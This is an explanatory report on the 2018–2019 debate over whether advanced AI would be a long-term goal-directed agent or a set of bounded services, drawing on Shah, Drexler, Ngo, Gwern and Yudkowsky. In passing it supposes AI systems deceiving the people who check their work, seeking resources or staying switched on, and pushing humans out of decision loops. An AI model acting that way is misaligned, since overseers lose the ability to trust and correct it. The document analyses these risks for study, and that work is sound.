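# How the 2018–2019 predictions about goal-directed AI fared against the AI agents of 2024–2026

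## What the argument of 2018–2019 was about

In 2018 and 2019, researchers studying the long-term risks of artificial intelligence disagreed about what form advanced AI would take. Many pictured a machine that would plan far ahead and act in the world to achieve a goal. Others thought that a collection of AI services, each doing a job on request and then stopping, could become just as capable. The Cambridge reading group Engineering Safe AI summed up the disputed premise in its meeting notice *Goals vs Utility Functions*: a general AI "will necessarily optimize a long-term, explicit, simple goal".

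The premise mattered because a well-known argument for AI risk starts from it. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, set out that argument in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*: a very intelligent system can make long-term plans to achieve its goals, so if people get those goals even slightly wrong, the system ends up working against them. If advanced AI has no long-term goals, this argument fails, although people could still misuse such AI or lose control of it in other ways.

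Shah's essay belonged to a short series. Adam Shimi's *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* (2021) describes the series as, to its authors' knowledge, the first widely read work to question whether AI would inevitably have goals. The other main text was *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report of some 200 pages that Eric Drexler of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published in January 2019. Drexler proposed Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), a model in which general intelligence is a property of many services together, including the service of developing new ones.

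### The terms

A travel assistant shows how the main terms differ. In its simplest form, the assistant takes a date and a destination and returns a list of flights. The traveller picks one and buys the ticket. This is tool AI, which supplies information or predictions and leaves every action to a person.

A second version of the assistant books the flight. The traveller asks for the cheapest morning flight to Lisbon on 3 May. The assistant opens an airline's website, finds that the fare is no longer available, tries another airline and pays. This version is an agent, because it takes a sequence of actions in an environment and reacts to the results. It is also an AI service, meaning a system that performs a kind of task on request, within limits. Drexler wrote that services typically aim "to deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". The two terms overlap in other cases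 too. Drexler counted driving a car as a service, and driving also involves acting in an environment and reacting to the results.

A third version gets a brief in January to see all the clients this year and keep the cost down. It chooses which trips to make and when. In spring it joins a loyalty scheme whose benefits will only come in autumn, and when an airline goes bankrupt in June it replans the rest of the year's trips. This version is strongly goal-directed because it chooses actions for the outcome they bring about and adapts when circumstances change. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Katja Grace, 2021) defines the term similarly, as "consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely".

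Goal-directedness comes in degrees. The booking assistant has a little of it, since it tried a second airline when booking with the first one failed, but it has no goals for what happens after the ticket arrives.

Shah gave no formal definition, but he offered a test. One program plays noughts and crosses by searching through the possible moves and picking the best. Another looks up its move in a table that lists a reply to every position. The two play identically under the normal rules. If the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the searching program still plays perfectly, while the table program keeps making lines of three and loses to almost anyone. The difference shows up only in a new situation, where the idea of a goal helps to predict what the searching program will do but gives the wrong answer about the table program.

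Shah at first did not count a system as goal-directed if it pursued an aim only because it was following another agent. On that view, even the assistant with the year-long brief might not count, provided that it dropped its plan as soon as the traveller changed their mind. He later gave up this usage in a comment under the essay, though he still thought the distinction mattered. Under the definition used here, the assistant is goal-directed no matter who supplied the goal, and whether it gives up the goal on request has to be checked separately.

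The remaining term comes from decision theory. An expected-utility maximizer is a system whose choices always favour the option with the highest probability-weighted value under one fixed scale of value. For an action *a* with possible outcomes *o*, the quantity is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

where P is the probability of the outcome given the action, U is the value of the outcome, and the sum runs over all the outcomes. Suppose that a punctual arrival on a direct flight is worth 10 and a punctual arrival on a cheaper connecting flight is worth 12, because of the money saved, while a late arrival is worth 0 either way. If the direct flight is punctual 95% of the time and the connection 70% of the time, the expected utilities are 9.5 and 8.4, and a maximizer books the direct flight. It would have to use the same scale in every other choice too.

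Coherence is the looser idea behind this. A system is coherent if its choices fit together as if they served one consistent set of preferences. An incoherent travel assistant might prefer Madrid to Lisbon, Rome to Madrid, and Lisbon to Rome. If it starts with a ticket to Lisbon and will pay €10 for each swap to a city it prefers, then after three swaps it has a Lisbon ticket again and has lost €30. The coherence arguments generalize from cases like this. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) says that an entity whose preferences break the axioms of expected utility theory is vulnerable to losing things it values.

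### Three separate questions

People in this debate often treated three questions as one: whether a system acts, whether it pursues long-term goals, and whether its choices are coherent. Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives*, a standard reference for the risk argument, shows how easily this happens. Shah quoted its definition of an artificial intelligence as a system that "has goals which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world", which already includes both acting and having goals. Omohundro then argued that such a system would make itself rational and turn its goals into a utility function, which adds coherence. That may be a good argument about systems that fit the definition, but it doesn't establish whether a capable AI has to fit it.

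The travel assistant can give a different answer to each question:

- The version that books one flight acts, and has no goal beyond that booking.
- An adviser could pursue a long-term goal without acting at all. Imagine one that ranks flights so as to raise a travel company's commissions over the whole year, while the traveller still presses every button.
- The assistant with the year-long brief could chase its goal with some skill and still waste money by swapping hotels in a circle. Plenty of people run their lives this way.
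- An assistant that always books whichever airline comes first in the alphabet is perfectly consistent, and serves no outcome that anybody could name.

The last case follows an example from Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, published on 3 December 2018, which describes an agent that always takes the action whose name starts with "A" and a robot that only twitches. Both qualify as expected-utility maximizers, because one can always write down a scale that gives a point for whatever the system does. So knowing that a system is an expected-utility maximizer does not help much in predicting its behavior until somebody restricts what the scale may refer to, for example to outcomes such as money saved or meetings held.

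Long-term goals are also distinct from goals in general. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* (2021) lists five properties from Shimi's review: a restricted space of goals, usefulness for explaining behaviour, efficiency, adaptation to a changed environment, and consideration of long-term consequences. A system could score high on adaptation and low on consideration of long-term consequences. This matters for present-day agents, which may work around obstacles for hours within one task but carry no aim into the next.

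### Who disagreed with whom

It is tempting to sort the authors into a camp that expected agents and a camp that expected services, but they don't sort well.

Shah distinguished the claim that intelligence by itself implies goals from the claim that people are particularly likely to build AI that has them. He disputed the first, but on the second he was much closer to the people he was criticizing. He "wholeheartedly" agreed that nobody would build an intelligent version of the twitching robot, and he expected people to develop goal-directed systems by default, because most of what they want from AI is easy to state as a goal. He argued that if goals come from human choices, researchers can look for other designs.

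Drexler expected that people would want systems that plan and act in the world, and his model has room for "stable, task-oriented AI agents". He thought progress could happen without a single, general, self-modifying agent driving it. An agent that books flights or writes software is therefore not evidence against his view.

Richard Ngo fits neither side. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he called Drexler's ideas important but said he was sceptical about many of the conclusions. He had also written one of the essays on the Cambridge group's reading list. According to the group's notice, all the essays on that list found the usual arguments for the long-term-goal premise insufficient.

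### The AI that they could see

The most impressive agents of the time played games. DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten the best human Go players, and OpenAI Five, a team of neural networks, played the video game Dota 2. Such systems learned largely by reinforcement learning (RL), which makes behaviour that earns a higher numerical reward more likely. Training runs in episodes, each a complete attempt at a task, such as a single match.

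These systems acted and were very good at winning, but by Shah's test they were still only weakly goal-directed, because they coped badly with anything new. OpenAI Five, for example, had learned by playing against itself. Shah thought that the trick of standing still to turn invisible had probably never come up in its training, and that it would probably handle the trick badly. He described the AI systems of the day in general as "particularly bad at generalizing to new situations".

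Most AI in commercial use was narrower. Drexler listed translation, image recognition, speech recognition and internet search. His favourite example was translation, where the system takes in text, outputs text and is finished. He thought a translation system could contain an enormous amount of knowledge about the world and use it only to translate. He also pointed to early automation of AI research, where software searched for better network designs, though people still had to define the set of designs to search.

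OpenAI published GPT-2 in February 2019, a month after Drexler's report. GPT-2 was a language model, a neural network trained on a large collection of web pages to predict the next piece of text, and it could continue almost any passage a user typed in. It took no actions and kept no plan from one passage to the next, so it looked like a tool, and a rather unreliable one. The agents of 2024–2026 descend from models of this kind, with added software that lets them act. The leading examples in 2018 had been game players and single-purpose services. A general text predictor is neither, so some of the older expectations have to be reinterpreted before anyone can check them.

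### How to score the predictions

To score a prediction fairly, we need the author's words or a close paraphrase, and the date and scope of the claim. Drexler's report came out in January 2019, but he wrote and circulated its parts between December 2016 and November 2018, so "today" in it can mean any point in those two years. Grace's essay and the AI Impacts page date from 2021, so they help clarify the earlier arguments but don't count as predictions from 2018–2019.

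This report gives each prediction one of four verdicts. A hypothetical example is a 2019 prediction that by 2026 companies would sell assistants that book and pay for whole trips without asking the user.

- **Borne out:** such assistants are on sale, and customers use them that way.
- **Partly borne out:** the assistants plan and book, but stop for approval before they pay.
- **Contradicted:** companies tried this and went back to selling lists of flights.
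- **Not yet testable:** the prediction was really about assistants that surpass every human travel agent, and none exists.

The verdict depends on the scope of the claim, and the sources contain several kinds of claim that need different evidence. Drexler (2019) called his model "Mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive" in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, slides for a workshop in Puerto Rico on 3 January.

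| Kind of claim | Example | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast | Drexler: the trends toward automated AI research and broader AI services will continue | The trends stall or reverse |
| Possibility | Drexler: intelligent systems need not be utility-maximizing agents | Repeated failure to build a capable system of any other kind |
| Conditional | Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*: an agent that maximizes an explicitly represented utility function will usually be goal-driven | Agents of that design that are mostly not goal-driven |
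| Recommendation | Drexler: developers should deliberately keep to the services pattern | Nothing, as a forecast; one can ask whether developers followed it and how that went |

Some sentences combine a prediction about what will happen with a claim about what could. Drexler, for example, expected that services as different as translation and aircraft design "will or readily could" run on substantially distinct systems. If one general model ends up doing both jobs, the "will" half is false but the "readily could" half may still be true, so the two halves need separate verdicts.

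Claims about superintelligence are the hardest to test. Shah granted that people should not expect to notice failures of coherence in a superintelligent agent, since the agent could notice them too. A language model of 2026 that contradicts itself in front of a user doesn't refute this, because the claim concerns systems much smarter than the user. But if defenders can dismiss every awkward result by saying the model isn't superintelligent yet, no result could count against the theory. Where an author describes a pressure that should already operate on weaker systems, such as competition between companies or training that penalizes wasted effort, that pressure should produce some trend as models improve. AI Impacts, for example, describes the coherence arguments as suggesting a "non-zero pressure" on advanced AI to become more coherent. A trend in that direction supports the mechanism, and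 its absence across several generations of models would count against it, even while the claim about superintelligence remains untestable.

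## The case that AI would become agentic and coherent

Two independent arguments led people to expect AI with goals. The first was that an AI that acts is worth more to its users than one that advises, so companies and governments would build the kind that acts. The second was that an agent with conflicting preferences wastes money and effort, so a sufficiently powerful agent should end up looking like an expected-utility maximizer.

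### Why users would stop asking for advice

In the early 2010s Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested picturing advanced AI as something like Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and shows the best one, leaving the driver to decide what to do with it. He described both tools and agents as programs that first calculate which action would do best by some measure. A tool then displays that action, while an agent carries it out. Programmers can separate these two steps in most or all modern software, he wrote, so he thought they could build intelligent software that was not an agent.

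The independent writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that such an arrangement would not survive competition. Branwen published the essay in 2016 and kept adding to it, and the current text mentions GPT-4 and work from 2022. The main argument therefore predates the 2018–2019 debate, but some of the examples are newer and can't count as foresight.

The argument begins with what users want. A driver wants to arrive, and a trader wants profits more than excellent advice about shares. Whatever a person still has to do after the AI has produced its answer is a cost, and this cost matters more as the AI improves. Gwern explains why with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about speeding up one part of a process. If a person takes up a fraction *h* of the time for each decision, and the software becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor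 of

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

which can never exceed 1/*h*. Take a high-frequency trading firm where human oversight causes half of the delay. However fast its software gets, the firm can at most double its speed.

The incentive to remove the overseer grows as the software gets faster. At first, trading without the overseer would make the firm twice as fast. Once the software runs ten times faster, the overseer causes ten-elevenths of the remaining delay, so removing them would make the firm eleven times faster.

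Human checks also become less useful. In "advanced chess", a human and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the humans were often weaker players who mostly picked from moves the program suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, some as trivial as a mouse slip, increasingly decided games. People who rely on a program also lose the skill they would need to check it, like drivers who follow directions without looking at the road signs.

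Gwern concluded that users would systematically prefer agents to tools "unless they're considerably worse". He allowed that laws, fear of rare disasters and the risk of one fault hitting many systems at once could slow or stop adoption, but said that the pressure to adopt agents would always be there. This makes the forecast hard to refute, because if a market has no agents, the pressure may not yet have overcome these obstacles. The forecast is easiest to test where mistakes do little harm and results are quick to check, because the obstacles are weakest there. High-frequency trading is a less clear test, because firms gain speed by removing people but then have nobody able to step in when something breaks. Gwern gives the losses of the trading firm Knight Capital as an example.

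Even Google Maps might not be a pure tool. Gwern assumes that Google constantly tests changes on its users and keeps the ones that increase traffic and advertising revenue. If so, the company and its software together steer drivers towards an outcome, although the software only displays routes. A later addition to the essay describes YouTube replacing a system that predicted the next video with one that learned by RL. The work's lead author said in May 2019 that it was YouTube's largest launch improvement in two years, because it could lead users to new kinds of content instead of offering them what they already knew. RL made this recommender more goal-directed, even though users still chose what to click.

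### Shah's list

Shah doubted that intelligence by itself implies goals, but in January 2019 he listed reasons people might build AI that has them. One is that people have goals and want AI to help achieve them. He pointed out that this only implies that the person and the AI together should pursue the goal. But if the AI is much more intelligent than the person, the person should delegate nearly every decision to it, and then the AI will look mostly goal-directed too.

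Shah also saw a way to avoid this. The person could set a task each morning, and the AI could plan only for that day. He thought such a system could be extremely powerful, and probably still unsafe, without any long-term goal.

Another of his reasons is that goals help AI to do better than people. He gave the example of AlphaGo's move 37, which surprised expert players in 2016. A program that only copies people is less likely to find such a move than one that searches for whatever wins. Shah called this a good argument, since there are few other known ways for an AI to exceed human performance. The argument supports giving an AI goals but not letting it act, since a program could search for the winning move and then merely show it to a player.

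He thought RL was the most likely way for AI to exceed human performance. In RL theory, a system should maximize its reward over the rest of time. In practice, training ran in episodes, so he expected a system's goals to extend only to the end of the episode. Longer episodes would produce longer-term goals, but he doubted that ordinary RL could work with very long episodes, because a system learning to run a company would have to practice being its chief executive from beginning to end many times. He therefore expected an AI chief executive to need another training method, which might not produce goals at all.

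### Why agents might also be more intelligent

Karnofsky's proposal assumed that a tool could be as intelligent as an agent. Gwern also disputed this, arguing first that an agent can always choose to only answer questions. The best agent should therefore be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting is useless and enough time to benefit from exploration.

Acting could make an AI better at answering questions. Suppose a program has to find the temperature, between 0 and 100 degrees, at which a component fails. If it is given results from tests at random temperatures, it will need a hundred or more to place the threshold within one degree. If it chooses the tests itself, it can start at 50 degrees, go on to 25 or 75 depending on the result, and keep halving the range, which takes seven tests. In simple cases like this, the number of tests needed to get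 the error down to ε grows with log(1/ε) when the program chooses and with 1/ε when it doesn't. Gwern cites a result of this form from research on active learning, in which a program picks the examples it learns from.

According to the essay, the same advantage appears at many levels. A neural network can learn which parts of its input to concentrate on and how long to compute before it answers. During training, a program can select the most useful examples or adjust the speed of learning, and software can also search for better network designs. At the outermost level, a system acts in the world and collects new data. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players. Playing against itself then took it from professional to superhuman strength, because it could explore positions that never came up in the human games. A collection of random robot-arm movements would probably contain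 no successful grip, so a program that learned only from that collection would never find out what success looks like. A robot can learn to grip by trying its best guess, seeing the result and trying again.

Gwern gives good evidence that learned choices improve AI, but most of those choices have little to do with long-term goals. By Gwern's standard, a translation network acts when it gives more weight to one word of a sentence than to another. It can do that thousands of times and still be the kind of bounded service Drexler described. The argument is stronger for experiments and self-play, where a system has to act to learn. Even then, how a system learned doesn't determine how people will use it. AlphaGo trained by playing whole games, but a Go player could still use it just to suggest the next move.

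Gwern also acknowledged drawbacks, calling RL "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch". Agents are harder to build, and training them can take far more computing power. But Gwern claimed that they eventually perform better, and expected the gap to widen as hardware improves and tasks get harder. That could still be true even if the best AI learned mainly from fixed datasets for a period.

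### Ngo's objections to services

Ngo's *Comments on CAIS*, from early 2019, applied similar reasoning to Drexler's model. Ngo was broadly sympathetic to the idea that AI services would replace people at most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single system could do nearly everything as well as the best human. For example, an AI might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, without understanding the law as they do. But he disagreed with Drexler about what would follow, and thought the most likely candidate for the first strongly superhuman general AI was an agent with open-ended goals.

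His central objection was that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak services are hard to combine into anything that can compete with a unified agent. He gave the example of writing his own comments, which required him to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas that kept changing as he wrote. He didn't see how one service could do the understanding and another the writing.

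Ngo objected to people deciding what each part of an AI does and what passes between the parts, not to AI having separate parts. Suppose the designers of a travel assistant build one module to record the traveller's wishes and another to search for flights, connected by a form with boxes for date, price and seat. The form has no box for a wish to avoid early flights unless the saving is large or the traveller's sister can drive her to the airport. If the designers train the whole system together, it can develop its own internal way of passing on such a wish, although people may not be able to read it. Ngo said that this kind of end-to-end training already beat other approaches on the fairly simple tasks of the time, because people aren't smart enough to understand how the best representations work. Drexler's model requires each service to do a specific, known task, and Ngo remarked that without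 this requirement one could call each lobe of the human brain a service.

He also expected many services to need the same basic abilities, so merging them would save effort. A merged system could pick up new tasks quickly, as people do, whereas separate services would need more training. His remaining reasons were weaker. Humans, the only known example of general intelligence, pursue open-ended goals, and AI researchers, like other people, tend to think in terms of individuals with goals. Shah also considered the human example but thought a sample of one was hardly any evidence.

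Ngo argued that even if services came first, companies would still take people out of the loop for efficiency. A chief executive who couldn't improve on one AI's strategy or another AI's execution of it would no longer have a function. The company might then join its narrow AIs into one system and tell it to maximize shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

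The services would also need an overseer to allocate them across a large project. It would need a broad understanding of the world, and probably very long training episodes to learn to carry out and monitor complex plans. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services as well. In that case, he wrote, they really disagreed about how competitive such a system would be. Experiments with much weaker AI can start to answer that question by comparing a single agent with a set of specialized services on the same long task.

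### From wasted money to a prediction about AI

The traveller who paid €30 to get back to a Lisbon ticket had preferences that ran in a circle. An agent can lose in the same way without any obvious circle, simply by trading at inconsistent rates. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing proponent of the argument for AI risk, gave an example in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange, and makes three trades:

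1. She gives 8 apples for 2 oranges, and has 0 apples and 3 oranges.
2. She gives 1 orange for 2 apples, and has 2 apples and 2 oranges.
3. She gives 1 orange for 3 apples, and has 5 apples and 1 orange.

Alice paid four apples for each orange she bought and got two or three for each one she sold. She lost three apples and gained nothing. This is a loss even if she prefers oranges to apples, as long as apples are worth something to her. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy, in this case refusing every trade, does strictly better.

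The argument also works in reverse. If nobody can rearrange Alice's trades to leave her with more fruit, then her trades fit some fixed set of rates, such as two apples for an orange and half an apple for a plum. One can express all these rates in a single unit, called utility.

The argument about probabilities uses bets. Suppose Alice gives a coin a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. She should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 on heads and 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 on tails. If she buys both, she spends $1.30 and gets back $1 however the coin lands, so she is sure to lose 30 cents. She would avoid this loss if her probabilities added up to 1. Fixed utilities and proper probabilities together give the expected-utility maximizer.

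None of these numbers has to exist inside the agent. Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible with $100 million. Roughly speaking, he will fund every option that saves a life for less than some amount, say $500,000, and reject the more expensive ones. His choices then look as if he had put a price on a human life, even if he finds the idea repugnant and has never thought of a figure.

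So far this only describes good decisions. Predicting how AI will behave also requires a reason to expect the bad ones to disappear. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, a companion text by Yudkowsky, argues that strong and general optimization should remove behaviour that is plainly worse than an easily found alternative. An AI that kept paying for swaps like the traveller's might notice the waste and change itself, or its programmers might notice first and correct it. After enough of these corrections, the only inconsistencies left would be ones that people cannot predict, so people would do best to think of the AI as an expected-utility maximizer.

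Critics have attacked the step from losing money to being incoherent. *There are no coherence theorems*, a later reply, points out that money-pump arguments rest on substantive assumptions that may be false, which a real theorem would not need. The Lisbon case assumes that the traveller takes each offer as it comes. A traveller who saw all three swaps coming might refuse the first one and keep both the €30 and the odd preferences. The fruit example also assumes that Alice wants more fruit. Without some assumption of that kind, any behaviour fits some scale of value, as Shah objected.

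### The limit and the way there

Yudkowsky conceded that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. His claim is about the coherence humans can observe, so if a powerful AI's behavior is circular in a way no human can detect, the AI is still coherent for human purposes. Similarly, a beginner at chess can't predict where a grandmaster will make a mistake, even though grandmasters do make mistakes.

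This claim is about the limiting case of an AI that has already undergone a great deal of optimization. Yudkowsky thought there was a 75% chance that an agent powerful enough to affect humanity's survival would have been under strong, general optimization pressure. An exception might be a system that gets its power from running a fixed set of algorithms on an enormous scale, while its developers prevent it from improving itself.

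The theory predicts much less about weaker systems. The Arbital text describes incoherent agents becoming coherent as they undergo more optimization, but it gives no dates or speeds and doesn't claim that each new model will be more consistent than the last. The mechanism does suggest that harmful and obvious inconsistencies should disappear first, because somebody will notice them. For example, developers will soon fix a travel assistant that keeps paying to swap hotels, but one that names a different favourite city every day may keep doing so for years. Grace's 2021 version of the argument for AI Impacts makes equally limited claims.

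The two arguments support each other up to a point. Once a company lets an AI spend money, inconsistent choices cost the company money, which gives it a reason to train them away. But if the AI only books single trips, it needs to be consistent only within each booking, and the company gains nothing from giving it a goal for the year. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a stronger connection, saying that AIs tend to become more driven as training makes them more effective. Language-model agents already existed by then, so this restates the position and isn't an early prediction.

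### Expectations to check

None of these expectations came with a deadline.

- **Users will prefer AI that acts to AI that advises, unless it is considerably worse.** Gwern, 2016, with later revisions. The claim covers competitive settings such as markets and warfare, and allows for delays due to law or fear of disasters.
- **AI that chooses its own data, computation and experiments will be more capable than AI that doesn't.** Gwern, 2016, with later revisions. This applies to hard tasks, given enough data and computing power.
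- **People will by default build goal-directed AI.** Shah, January 2019. He meant powerful systems, and thought that people could choose other designs.
- **Companies will remove people from the loop when those people can't improve on the AI's decisions.** Ngo, early 2019. This concerns services that match or surpass the people who supervise them, and can be checked one job at a time.
- **Systems that learn how their parts should work together will beat systems in which people specify it.** Ngo, early 2019. He saw this happening already on simple tasks and expected it to hold for complex ones.
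- **The first strongly superhuman general AI will probably be an agent with open-ended goals.** Ngo, early 2019. Narrower services that replace most workers beforehand would not contradict it.
- **People will be unable to predict any incoherence in a sufficiently optimized agent.** Arbital, undated, and Yudkowsky's essay of 2017. This is a claim about the limit. For weaker systems it implies only that costly, visible inconsistencies should become rarer with more optimization.

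## The case for services without long-term goals

Drexler and Shah disputed different parts of the case for goal-directed AI. Drexler argued that people could get superintelligent help with any task without building any system that pursues long-term goals, while Shah argued that no theorem about rational choice implies that a capable system must have such goals.

Drexler criticized the idea of what he called an artificial general intelligence (AGI) agent, a single system that has every ability, improves by changing itself, and acts in the world to pursue its own broad goals.

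### How services could add up to general intelligence

Drexler pointed out that learning and doing a job are separate abilities, which is easy to miss because people use the same brain for both. If a brilliant scientist lost the ability to form new long-term memories, her colleagues would still call her intelligent. Software developers routinely separate the two by training a system, freezing it, testing it and sending out copies that do their job without learning anything more. A translation program therefore doesn't need the ability to build other AI.

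Self-driving cars show what developers gain from pooling experience. Suppose safe driving takes a million hours of experience. One car driving day and night would need 114 years to collect it, while ten thousand cars sending their records to a central developer would need 100 hours. In general, *N* cars cut the time to 1/*N*, and each car bears 1/*N* of the cost of training. If the developers promptly fix every new mistake, each car also has at most a 1/*N* chance of being the one that runs into it. Drexler concluded that a car that learned only from its own trips could not compete, and that "self-modification" is a poor default picture of how AI improves.

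Shah thought this missed the systems people were worried about. After its developers stop training it, a system with external memory can still learn and plan while it works. How separate learning is from work therefore depends on what the developers let the system remember once it is deployed.

Drexler then moves from single services to general ability. No single task needs every skill, but people will keep asking for new services, and developing a service is itself a set of tasks. Suppose a clinic wants software to plan its appointments. One service asks the staff what they need, another proposes a design from existing components, another trains it, and another tries to make it fail. After the release, another collects complaints and prepares the next version. If AI can do all of these jobs, the collection of services can acquire any skill that AI can have, although no single service has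 them all.

Drexler said that "comprehensive" in Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) means in effect the same as "general" in AGI. Anyone who claims that an AGI agent could do something the services could not must therefore argue that the services model is unworkable or incoherent. CAIS is thus general partly by definition. Whether a collection of services would work as well and as cheaply as one integrated system remains open, and Ngo said this was where he disagreed.

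AI research fits the same pattern. Drexler's argument has three steps:

1. Advances in AI will make it possible to automate all human tasks bit by bit.
2. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks.
3. So advances in AI will make it possible to automate all of AI research bit by bit.

Once this is under way, each advance helps produce the next. A service that finds a better training method improves the services that design networks, and these produce better tools for finding training methods. No system has to rewrite itself, just as no researcher has to for the field to advance. Drexler thought the process could become very fast. He saw little need for people to supervise each step of basic research, because it produces algorithms and doesn't act on the world. He expected people to guide the applications, and to move over time from technical work to describing tasks and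 judging results.

### Why build an AGI agent at all?

Drexler considered two reasons why AGI agents might be unavoidable. Self-improving AI might become an AGI agent, or such agents might be so valuable that nobody could resist building them. He answered the first by describing automated research, in which improvement happens across many systems. He answered the second by arguing that AGI agents offer "no compelling value". Armies and companies compete to achieve results, such as a disarmed opponent or a working spacecraft, and if services can deliver these, nobody gains by combining all the abilities in one self-directed system.

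He also claimed that building AGI agents and using them safely both require conceptual breakthroughs, while services grow out of existing research practice. He argued in part that treating a complicated process as a single unit doesn't make it simpler. An AGI agent has to include everything in a full set of research and application services, and it also has to be integrated and autonomous. Any breakthrough that made this possible would also help developers of services, who could use it more easily.

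The claim about breakthroughs is less well supported than the rest, because Drexler mostly appealed to a widespread view that AGI needs breakthroughs. Shah's reason was more specific. He doubted that the training methods of the time could produce very long-term planning. The one exception he could imagine was training a system by RL in an environment so complex that only long-term planners do well.

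Drexler thought someone would probably build an AGI agent "unless actively prevented", because services that can build any AI can also help to build that one, and many people want to realize the dream of AGI. He hoped that by then people would have superintelligent services for security and advice. He also saw no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents. One of his examples was a system with internet access and the objective of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts. It might bet on a fall in share prices and then crash a power grid.

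An agent with long-term goals would therefore not refute him just by existing, but it would count against him if it came first or could do valuable things that services could not match.

### Why optimization might narrow a system

An instrumental goal is something, such as money, computing power or staying switched on, that a system seeks because it helps with many other goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that a wide range of final goals would lead an intelligent agent to seek such things. Drexler replied that this range does not include every goal. A program that translates a sentence and then stops gains nothing from still existing next year. Bostrom had also argued that how intelligent a system is places almost no limit on which goals it can have. If so, a superintelligent system can have the goal of translating one sentence.

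A narrow subject is not enough, however. Drexler recalled a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that a machine with the sole aim of playing the best possible game of chess could still want to turn all available resources into chess-playing machinery. The limits have to apply to the time the task takes, the resources it uses and the effects it has. They also have to enter into the score that developers optimize. A simple version would be

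score = quality of the result − cost of resources used − cost of unwanted effects

Suppose a travel assistant uses some of its computing time to work out how to get access to more servers. This wastes computing time and doesn't improve the booking, so optimizing for this score will tend to remove the behavior. The harder developers optimize, the less room remains for anything that doesn't raise the score. Drexler compared this to the way a race car cannot carry a load of passengers and a bus will never set a speed record. He wrote that optimized components of AI development systems would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination".

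The argument depends on how systems are scored. If developers don't penalize computing time, or if using more of it improves the result, optimization won't push towards leaner systems. Developers also can't penalize an unwanted effect until someone notices it. And optimization removes only what doesn't help with the score. If an assistant can score higher by deceiving the person who checks the booking, training rewards deception like any other part of the task.

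Drexler accepted that general ability might require open-ended learning, as some people expected. Researchers were already training agents to seek out new experiences and to imagine the results of their actions. But he thought that practice on any number of bounded tasks would not by itself give a system the equivalent of a person's life goals. Developers could use the skills from such training in bounded services.

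He did think this kind of training had special risks, and gave the example of XiaoIce, a Microsoft chatbot. Its developers trained it to form supportive emotional relationships and to make conversations last as long as possible. A service like that could do harm while working exactly as intended.

### Which decisions people would hand over

Drexler agreed with Gwern that competition would push people out of some decisions. Computers react faster than people when steering vehicles, launching defensive missiles or trading shares, and a side that insists on human reactions may lose. He called these decisions tactical. In strategic decisions, more is at stake, speed matters less, and it is often unclear what would count as the best outcome. He wrote that an AI that can make excellent strategic decisions can also suggest excellent options, so people can use its intelligence without giving up control.

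Emergencies are the obvious difficulty, because they require fast decisions. Drexler pointed out that people can choose a strategy slowly and still react quickly, because they can decide in advance what to do. American planners, for example, spent decades on a nuclear strategy that provides for a very rapid counterstrike. If something happens that no plan covers, a leader can still choose from a list of good options by gut feeling. Drexler predicted that senior decision-makers would keep their authority unless somebody removed them by force.

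Ngo's example of a chief executive who can no longer improve on the AI's strategy is a hard case for this prediction. She might keep the right to choose and still approve the top option every time. Drexler wanted the AI to lay out costs, benefits and risks without steering her to one choice, which would leave her a real decision to make. Her signature would be there whether or not she was really deciding, so one would have to check how often she changes or rejects a proposal.

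The line between tactics and strategy is also vague, so the forecast is clearest for tasks at either extreme. Hiring a supplier or choosing the structure of a large program falls in between, because it takes days and matters a good deal, though far less than nuclear strategy.

### The robot that only twitches

Drexler observed that a system that does nothing, or that acts only once, can never contradict itself, so it satisfies the conditions of expected utility theory trivially. Shah's argument of December 2018 covers all behaviour. Take any system, and let *h* be everything that has happened so far and *a* an action. Then define a scale of value:

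U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the system would in fact do *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise

The system gets one point at every step, because it always does what it would do. Suppose the system is a robot that only twitches. Over three steps it scores 3, whereas it would score 2 if it picked up a spanner at one of them. Chance doesn't affect the score, because the robot gets its point for twitching whatever happens in the rest of the world. Its expected utility is therefore 3, the highest possible, which makes it a perfect expected-utility maximizer.

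The construction needs a small change if the robot can break. Suppose constant twitching would destroy the robot after three steps, but sitting still for the first step would let it twitch for the next nine. Sitting still first would earn 9 points instead of 3, so the constantly twitching robot would no longer be maximizing its score. A commenter who had co-written a paper with the same construction suggested giving no more points after the robot first departs from its usual behaviour. Shah agreed, explaining that he had assumed the robot runs forever.

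The trick works because the scale covers whole histories. It works even for the traveller who paid €30 to get back to a Lisbon ticket, since a scale can give that exact sequence of trades a high value. If the scale can consider only the ticket and money in hand at the end, and it values money, it can't favour those trades. The coherence arguments are much more informative about systems with goals for such end results, but one first has to show that an AI will have such goals.

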